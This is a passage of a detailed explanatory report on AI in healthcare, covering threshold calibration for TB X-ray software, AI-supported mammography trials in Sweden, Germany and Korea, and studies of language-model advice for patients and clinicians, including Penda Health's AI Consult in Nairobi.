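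All these figures probably overstate the software's performance. The survey tested sputum only from people who had symptoms or whose X-ray a physician considered abnormal. The results therefore omit people with TB who had neither, whose disease would also have been hard for the software to detect.

### Missed cases and tests per 1,000 people

The South African results allow thresholds to be compared by the number of missed cases and laboratory tests. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have TB, the 2% prevalence that Qin and colleagues used in their model. At a threshold of 3, CAD4TB has a sensitivity of 89.9%, so it finds 18 of the 20. Its specificity is 55.7%, so 434 of the other 980 people also score above the threshold, and 452 people in total need a laboratory test.

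| People with TB per 1,000 | Product and threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | Follow-up tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | CAD4TB at 3 | 18 | 2 | 452 |
| 20 | CAD4TB at 12 | 16 | 4 | 304 |
| 20 | Lunit at 0.09 | 18 | 2 | 310 |
| 100 | CAD4TB at 3 | 90 | 10 | 489 |
| 100 | CAD4TB at 12 | 81 | 19 | 346 |

Raising the CAD4TB threshold from 3 to 12 saves the programme 148 tests but misses about two more cases, or roughly one for every 80 tests saved. In a clinic where 100 people in 1,000 have TB, the same change saves almost as many tests but misses nine more cases, or one for every 16 tests saved. A community programme with few tests might reasonably choose 12, but that choice would be much harder to defend in the clinic. The clinic rows assume the same sensitivity and specificity as the others, although clinic patients would probably be sicker and their TB easier to see.

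Lunit at a threshold of 0.09 requires about as many tests as CAD4TB at a threshold of 12, but misses only two cases. This improvement comes from a better model, and CAD4TB does not match it at any threshold the study reports.

### WHO's procedure for setting a threshold

WHO now assesses individual TB detection products as well as the technology in general. In June 2025, it announced that six products met its standards after an independent evaluation (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). It still did not recommend the software for children under 15. In 2026, WHO began a pilot assessment of TB software for its prequalification scheme, which checks medical products for quality.

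WHO advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally, even for an approved product, then keep comparing the software's scores with human readings and laboratory results. Under the toolkit's procedure, a programme first defines where and on whom it will use the software. A city hospital, a health centre for miners and a rural community may each need a separate study. Everyone in the study then has an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever the software's score, so that researchers can count missed cases as well as false alarms. A free online tool calculates the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and costs at each threshold, and the programme chooses which threshold to use.

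To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 people with TB. If 2% of the population has TB, researchers must test 6,900 people to find that many. At 0.5%, they must test 27,600. A programme can reduce the work by using stored X-rays from people whose TB status it already knows, but only if those people resemble the people it plans to screen. Records from a TB clinic, for example, would overstate the software's sensitivity in community screening.

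The Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation that supports TB programmes, lists this full study as one of four strategies. The others are to set a threshold and leave it alone, to change it when problems appear, and to adjust it repeatedly as results come in. Leaving the threshold alone is risky even if the population stays the same, because a software update can change what a score means. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, CAD4TB's sensitivity at a threshold of 60 was 92% in version 6 and 88% in version 7. Version 7 was the better product overall, but a programme that updated without changing the threshold would have missed 50% more cases.

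### A threshold for an X-ray truck in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières chose its threshold by adjusting it repeatedly. The medical charity ran an X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, and installed version 7 of CAD4TB in October 2022.

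The team first ran the software on 641 X-rays that its radiologists had already read. The radiologists had referred 35% of those people for a laboratory test, and the team would have referred the same share with a threshold of 27. It started at 25 to miss fewer cases. But the laboratory could accept only 30 samples a day, while the truck screened up to 87 people, so the team could refer no more than about 35%. After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, only seven of the 473 samples from people who scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive, so the team raised the threshold again, to 32.

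The change from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 confirmed cases with scores of at least 28. The manufacturer recommended 60, which would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%. (The article's discussion gives 15.5%, which covers only the step from 50 to 60.)

Slow laboratory results could also leave patients untreated, because many people came to Tondo for temporary work at the port and could move away before their results arrived. A lower threshold could therefore find more cases but lead to fewer treatments if the extra samples delayed everyone's results. The project bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them, so the laboratory could handle more referrals without any change to the software.

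Staff sometimes disagreed with the software about individual X-rays, which lowered their confidence in it. Their confidence grew as they saw the test results and found that the team could adjust the threshold. Some also valued having a radiologist who could overrule a low score and refer the patient.

Unlike WHO's full procedure, the Manila method could not count people with TB who had a low score and felt well, because people below the threshold usually had a laboratory test only if they had symptoms. This group may have been large, since a quarter of the people with TB in the South African sample scored 27 or less on the same version of CAD4TB, and a 2016 survey in the Philippines found that 26% of people with TB had no symptoms.

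A full study, with everyone tested whatever their score, would have needed about 3,200 tests at the 4.3% rate of confirmed TB among the people screened, or more than 100 days of the laboratory's original capacity. The team could instead have tested a random sample of people with low scores. Testing 5% of the 5,386 people who scored below the threshold while it was 28 would have taken 269 tests, fewer than the next increase in the threshold saved. If none of the 269 had TB, the team could have been fairly confident that it was missing no more than about 60 cases in that group, compared with the 392 it had found.

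## AI reading of mammograms under different screening rules

Breast screening and colonoscopy provide the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors interpret images, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists without it, and did 44% fewer mammogram readings. The reduction depended on a Swedish rule that two radiologists read every mammogram. In an American clinic, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same procedure would slightly increase the number of readings.

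### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each screening mammogram, although a shortage of radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). American clinics generally use single reading. Two readers find more small cancers than one (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008).

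If a mammogram looks suspicious, the clinic may recall the woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. In the United States, one radiologist can make that decision alone. In Germany, two readers examine each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. Without AI, about 111 of every 1,000 German examinations go to a conference and 38 lead to a recall, so the conference dismisses about two-thirds of the suspicions.

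*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in screening. AI can replace one of two readers, sort examinations by risk, or advise a radiologist during a reading. If it replaces a reader in a European programme that uses two, one person still looks at the images, but in an American clinic that uses a single reader, nobody does. European programmes therefore need to know whether one radiologist with AI can match two without it, while American clinics need to know whether a radiologist does better with AI than alone.

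The cost of extra recalls also depends on how many women a programme already recalls:

| | Sweden | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading each mammogram | Two | Two | Usually one |
| Share of women recalled | 1.9% | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 25.5% | 14.9% | 4.1% |

The European figures are for women screened without AI in two studies, Sweden's MASAI and Germany's PRAIM. The American figures come from two studies summarised in NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. They cover 1998 to 2006, so current rates may differ. In the Swedish trial, recalls were 8% higher with AI, though this could be due to chance. The same proportional rise would mean between one and two extra recalls per 1,000 women in Sweden, but nearly seven in the United States.

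### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The United States adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of mammography software, before there was good evidence from routine practice. CAD marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at again. The Food and Drug Administration first approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. By 2008 clinics were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

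Tests on selected images had been encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) asked 19 radiologists to read 120 mammograms, first without CAD and then with it. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women who had been told their result was normal but developed cancer within two years. The radiologists identified 32% of these cases without CAD and 42% with it.

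Results in ordinary clinics were much worse. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. With CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but cancer detection did not change (*Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, Contemporary OB/GYN). A later study of 1.6 million mammograms found a smaller effect, with recalls rising from 8.4% to 8.9% and no gain in sensitivity (NEJM Clinician).

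Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when clinics had more experience with CAD. The extra false alarms had largely gone, with specificity at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. But CAD did not bring the promised increase in cancer detection, since sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without.

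Different base rates of cancer probably explain much of the gap between the test and the clinics. About one in four mammograms in Ciatto's test came from a woman who developed cancer, and radiologists had already missed all of those cancers. In Fenton's facilities, about one mammogram in 180 came from a woman diagnosed within a year, and radiologists would have found most of those cancers anyway. Readers there therefore had to dismiss many wrong marks for every useful one.

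Newer AI shows a similar gap. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81 on standard mammograms. AI did only about as well as radiologists when compared with their original readings of consecutive screening patients.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in routine screening, where its use affected the women's care. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 105,934 women took part at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Most were aged 40 to 74 and had a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Another 172 women declined to take part.

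A computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, so radiologists could not choose which cases were read with AI. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start, but the researchers asked them to look at the images before turning on the marks on suspicious areas. Readers were also supposed to recall women with the very highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

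Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in 2025, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
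| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists' willingness to overrule the software seems to have kept the number of extra false alarms small. They recalled only 39% of the women with the very highest scores, although they had been instructed to recall nearly all of them.

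The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Combined with the final totals, those rates imply about 7.2 and 4.5 among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more, which could explain the rise with AI but not the fall without it. The same radiologists read for both groups, so they might have become less careful without AI, as some researchers suspect of Polish endoscopists. But only about 58 cancers were found in the comparison group during this last period, so chance could easily account for the fall.

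### Cancers diagnosed between screenings

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not by itself show that screening has improved. Researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

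The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

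Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in sensitivity should be interpreted with care because the AI group had 420 known cancers (screening and interval cancers combined) and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have made the underlying numbers similar, so many of the 65 extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found later or never. Without those 65, sensitivity in the AI group would have been 273 out of 355, or 77%, and the gain would have been about half as large.

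The next screening round should help show which explanation is right. If AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find. The evidence from cancer types is mixed so far. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. There was also no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group).

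### Germany's PRAIM study

Radiologists in a German study could choose when to use AI, which made its effect harder to measure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use software from the German company Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

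Two radiologists still read every mammogram. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used Vara's viewer to submit the report. The software tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Before adjustment, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

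The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for a time, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and colleagues' notes did not display properly across different viewers at consensus conferences. The switching put more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. It also meant that some comparison readings were not really free of AI, because the radiologist already knew that the software had not tagged the examination as normal.

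Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan after discovering this. They adjusted for the pair of readers and the software's tag, and gave most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. They then tested the method on a placebo comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. They take this as a sign that no bias remained. But the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to account for much of the benefit.

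The safety net's alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but under double reading, the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged normal.

More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI finds the cancers that matter most, and it has not yet reported interval cancers.

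### Deliberately wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) directly tested what happens when radiologists see wrong advice immediately, which neither of the previous studies did. They asked 27 radiologists to each assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists were told came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

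The last column below combines the two accuracy figures for those 40 mammograms, 70% of which came with correct advice:

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The second and third columns of figures are a and b in the formula for reliability in use. The value of a was almost the same across the groups, but b was more than twice as high for the most experienced radiologists as for the least experienced. Even so, the most experienced scored only about one point more than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in a clinic could lead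 to needless recalls.

These figures can't be used as error rates for a screening programme, because the advice was wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. The study also counted readers as wrong if they chose a neighbouring BI-RADS category, even if the recall decision would have been the same. The published comparison includes no readings without advice, so some of the errors may not have been due to automation bias. The advantage of experience is uncertain because only five readers were very experienced. Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between experience and the effect of AI on chest X-ray reading.

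Dratsch suggests showing how confident the software is and making users feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). MASAI and PRAIM used a different safeguard and withheld the software's marks until the radiologist had read the images. But both showed radiologists some of the software's advice earlier, MASAI through risk scores and PRAIM through "normal" tags. Hernström and colleagues showed the risk scores early on purpose, to make radiologists more alert with high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones.

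### What an American clinic could expect

There are good reasons to expect some benefit from AI in the United States. Breast cancer looks much the same on an American mammogram as on a Swedish one, and PRAIM found a benefit across five makes of mammography machine. AI also seems more likely to show an advantage in the United States because the comparison there is with one reader rather than two. In MASAI, mostly single reading with AI found more cancers than double reading. If two readers find more cancers than one reader does, the advantage over a single reader without AI should be even larger.

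The best available test of that argument is AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). This supports using AI with single reading, but the gain was about half of Sweden's, although the argument implies it should have been larger. Differences in the software, women and radiologists could all have contributed. AI-STREAM also did not randomly assign women to have their mammograms read with or without AI.

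The size of the gain also depends on the reading protocol. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection rose by only about 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines this result with those from MASAI and AI-STREAM to get an average increase of 13%, but advises against using the average because the three studies addressed different questions.

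MASAI's reduction in reading work would not transfer to clinics that read each mammogram only once. Under the Swedish procedure, such a clinic would have to read about 720 of every 10,000 mammograms a second time, even before any consensus meetings. AI could still save time if it made each reading faster. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. However, normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study could not measure reading times without AI.

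The greatest risk is that the software will increase recalls. Swedish radiologists who recalled 2% of women rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. American radiologists, who recall women several times as often, might reject fewer, and they usually have no consensus meeting to reconsider the decision. The first American studies of CAD show that software can add many recalls without finding more cancers. Modern AI may be accurate enough to avoid this, but a trial in a programme with very low recall rates cannot establish that.

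The readers' experience also differs. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. Lehman's study included 271 American radiologists and about 626,000 mammograms over seven years, or roughly 330 a year each. This average understates their workload because the study counted only digital mammograms at participating facilities, but it suggests that many had much less practice than the Swedish readers. If Dratsch's results carry over to clinics, less experienced readers would be more likely to follow the software's mistakes.

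Many American women have a mammogram every year, so a missed cancer has less time to grow before the next screening. Finding it one round earlier might therefore bring a smaller benefit than in Sweden. The different screening intervals also make published sensitivities misleading to compare, because American studies usually count cancers diagnosed within one year, while MASAI counted them for two. Lehman's sensitivity of 87%, compared with 74% in Sweden, does not mean that American readers missed fewer cancers.

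A clinic buying the software now would probably also get a different version from the one used in the MASAI trial. In Norwegian data, Transpara version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for MASAI's version 1.7 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. The update may therefore improve the sorting of examinations without helping radiologists find many more of the cancers they now miss.

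An American clinic could measure AI's effect on recalls itself. If it randomly assigned about 10,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recalls from 8.4% to 10%. It would need about 350,000 women to detect an increase in cancers found as large as the one in Korea, so it would have to rely on a much larger trial that used single reading.

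## Language-model advice for clinicians and for the public

A language model works from what its user types, whereas mammography software receives the same image whichever radiologist is on duty. The chance that the model's advice is right (q in the formula for reliability in use) therefore depends on the operator as well as the software and the setting. Developers often test medical models on complete written cases, so these tests don't measure the operator's effect.

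### Members of the public with a chatbot

About 16% of American adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much such advice helps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study of 1,298 people. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any other source they would normally use. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in April or May 2024.

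Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations with participants. The success rate had therefore fallen by roughly 30 percentage points by the time the model answered, and it fell by about as much again between the model's answer and the user's. Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, attributes the first drop partly to users who left out details. The models also sometimes focused on a single term or gave different answers to similar descriptions of symptoms. Users then misinterpreted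 some of the advice.

People without medical training may also struggle to tell a good answer from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. This small study suggests that a more accurate answer will not always leave a patient better informed.

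The models in the Oxford study were much weaker at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions, even when given the full scenario. A newer product, ChatGPT Health, has a similar weakness. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on written cases, without users. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It did better when the cases included vital signs or laboratory results, which people at home often do not have.

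Ranji advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. The Oxford study supports the weaker conclusion that 2024 models gave people no advantage over their usual sources.

### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model without requiring anyone to write a question. Its clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinics' tool, AI Consult, which works inside the electronic medical record.

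Whenever an officer fills in an important field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. These fields cover the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The software also sends a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of mild and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
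|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

The officer can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert. Yellow alerts can matter too. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

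Penda chose this design after earlier ones worked less well. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. It preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at greater length because officers needed the advice while they could still act on it.

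The timing also means that officers record a judgement before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to a model if they saw its recommendation first. AI Consult still depends on the officer's observations, however. It can flag a missing temperature, but it can't detect a cough that the officer has not written down.

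### Before and after managers coached staff

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 of the officers' visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

In the first month, officers had initial training but no further encouragement to use the tool, and they seem to have taken little notice of it. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could compare how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The share was 35% to 40% in both groups.

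Managers then began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits and coached officers every week. Penda told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. It publicly recognised those who used the tool well. Penda also coached officers to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

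The table shows how much lower the error rate was for officers with the tool than for those without it:

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% lower | 31.8% lower |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% lower | 10.3% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% lower | 16.0% lower |
| Treatment | 4.3% lower | 12.7% lower |

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so any real increase in benefit in the later period came from changes in how the tool was set up and used. Besides the coaching, Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds during the first month, after finding that it was slow in busy clinics, and adjusted the alert thresholds. The published margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the improvement between periods for either diagnosis or treatment.

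The fall in unresolved red alerts is stronger evidence that officers changed what they did. An officer who knows that managers are watching this figure could clear an alert by rewording the notes, but the colours of treatment alerts did reflect the quality of care. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. They found errors in the choice of tests in about 30% of visits, whatever the colour.

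A third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error. An officer who took the tick as proof that the plan was sound would make errors of omission. Errors also remained common overall. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

Among officers with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of the deskilling that researchers suspect in Polish endoscopists. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that the software doesn't flag. The tenth of officers who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end, so coaching did not work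 for everyone.

The physicians judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. Some of the apparent improvement in care could therefore come from better record-keeping, particularly in history-taking, where the gain was largest. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

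### A trial that measured patients' recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients recover. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which still used GPT-4o. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, the trial's main outcome.

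Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

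Experts were again more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Penda's earlier results suggest why this might have little effect on recovery. Physicians had found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors evidently caused no detectable harm within two weeks, so preventing some of them would change few outcomes. The researchers calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

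Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. This is far above the 12% to 26% of sepsis alerts that proved correct in the hospital studies, although "appropriate" is an easier standard to meet than having the disease confirmed. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

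The trial added no extra incentives to use the tool because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure its effect in routine care. They acknowledge that uneven use may have weakened that effect. Penda's earlier coaching had halved the number of unresolved red alerts, so a trial that included similar coaching might have found a larger benefit. That benefit could not have been very large, because so few treatments failed.

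Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the gap. The trial began four days after Penda's first study ended, in the same network and with about the same number of officers. Unless the trial kept the first study's groups, many officers in its comparison group had just used AI Consult for 11 weeks and may have retained what they learned.

Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and the model cost four cents per patient to run. This comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

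### Physicians with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is an older study still commonly cited for the gap in performance between a model and the physicians who use it. It tested 50 American physicians in late 2023. Some could consult GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, as well as their usual references, while others had only the references. Graders scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps.

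A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, used a similar scoring method with physicians who had taken a course on AI. The trial's registration lists GPT-4o as the model.

| | United States, late 2023 | Pakistan, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Physicians who took part | 50 | 58 |
| Score without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
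| Score with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Model alone | 92% | About 83% |

The American physicians gained almost nothing, while the Pakistani physicians gained about 28 percentage points. The Pakistani physicians had a newer model, and they started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement. Their gain cannot show what the AI training added, because everyone in the trial had taken the course and the trial randomised only access to the model. According to its abstract, the result nevertheless underscores the need for AI education.

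In both trials, the model alone did better than physicians who could consult it. Goh and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts may explain part of the gap, since they had refined their own prompts to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians wrote theirs during the test. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody has tested the explanations for this result. The gap does not justify leaving physicians out, because clinicians had already gathered, selected and summarised the facts in these cases, which is much of the work of diagnosis.

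### Deliberately wrong advice in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how errors in a model's recommendations affect physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of looking at recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trained doctor should have been able to identify the errors.

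Physicians offered unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered some wrong advice. If the second group also scored 90.5% on its three cases with sound advice, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than these figures show.

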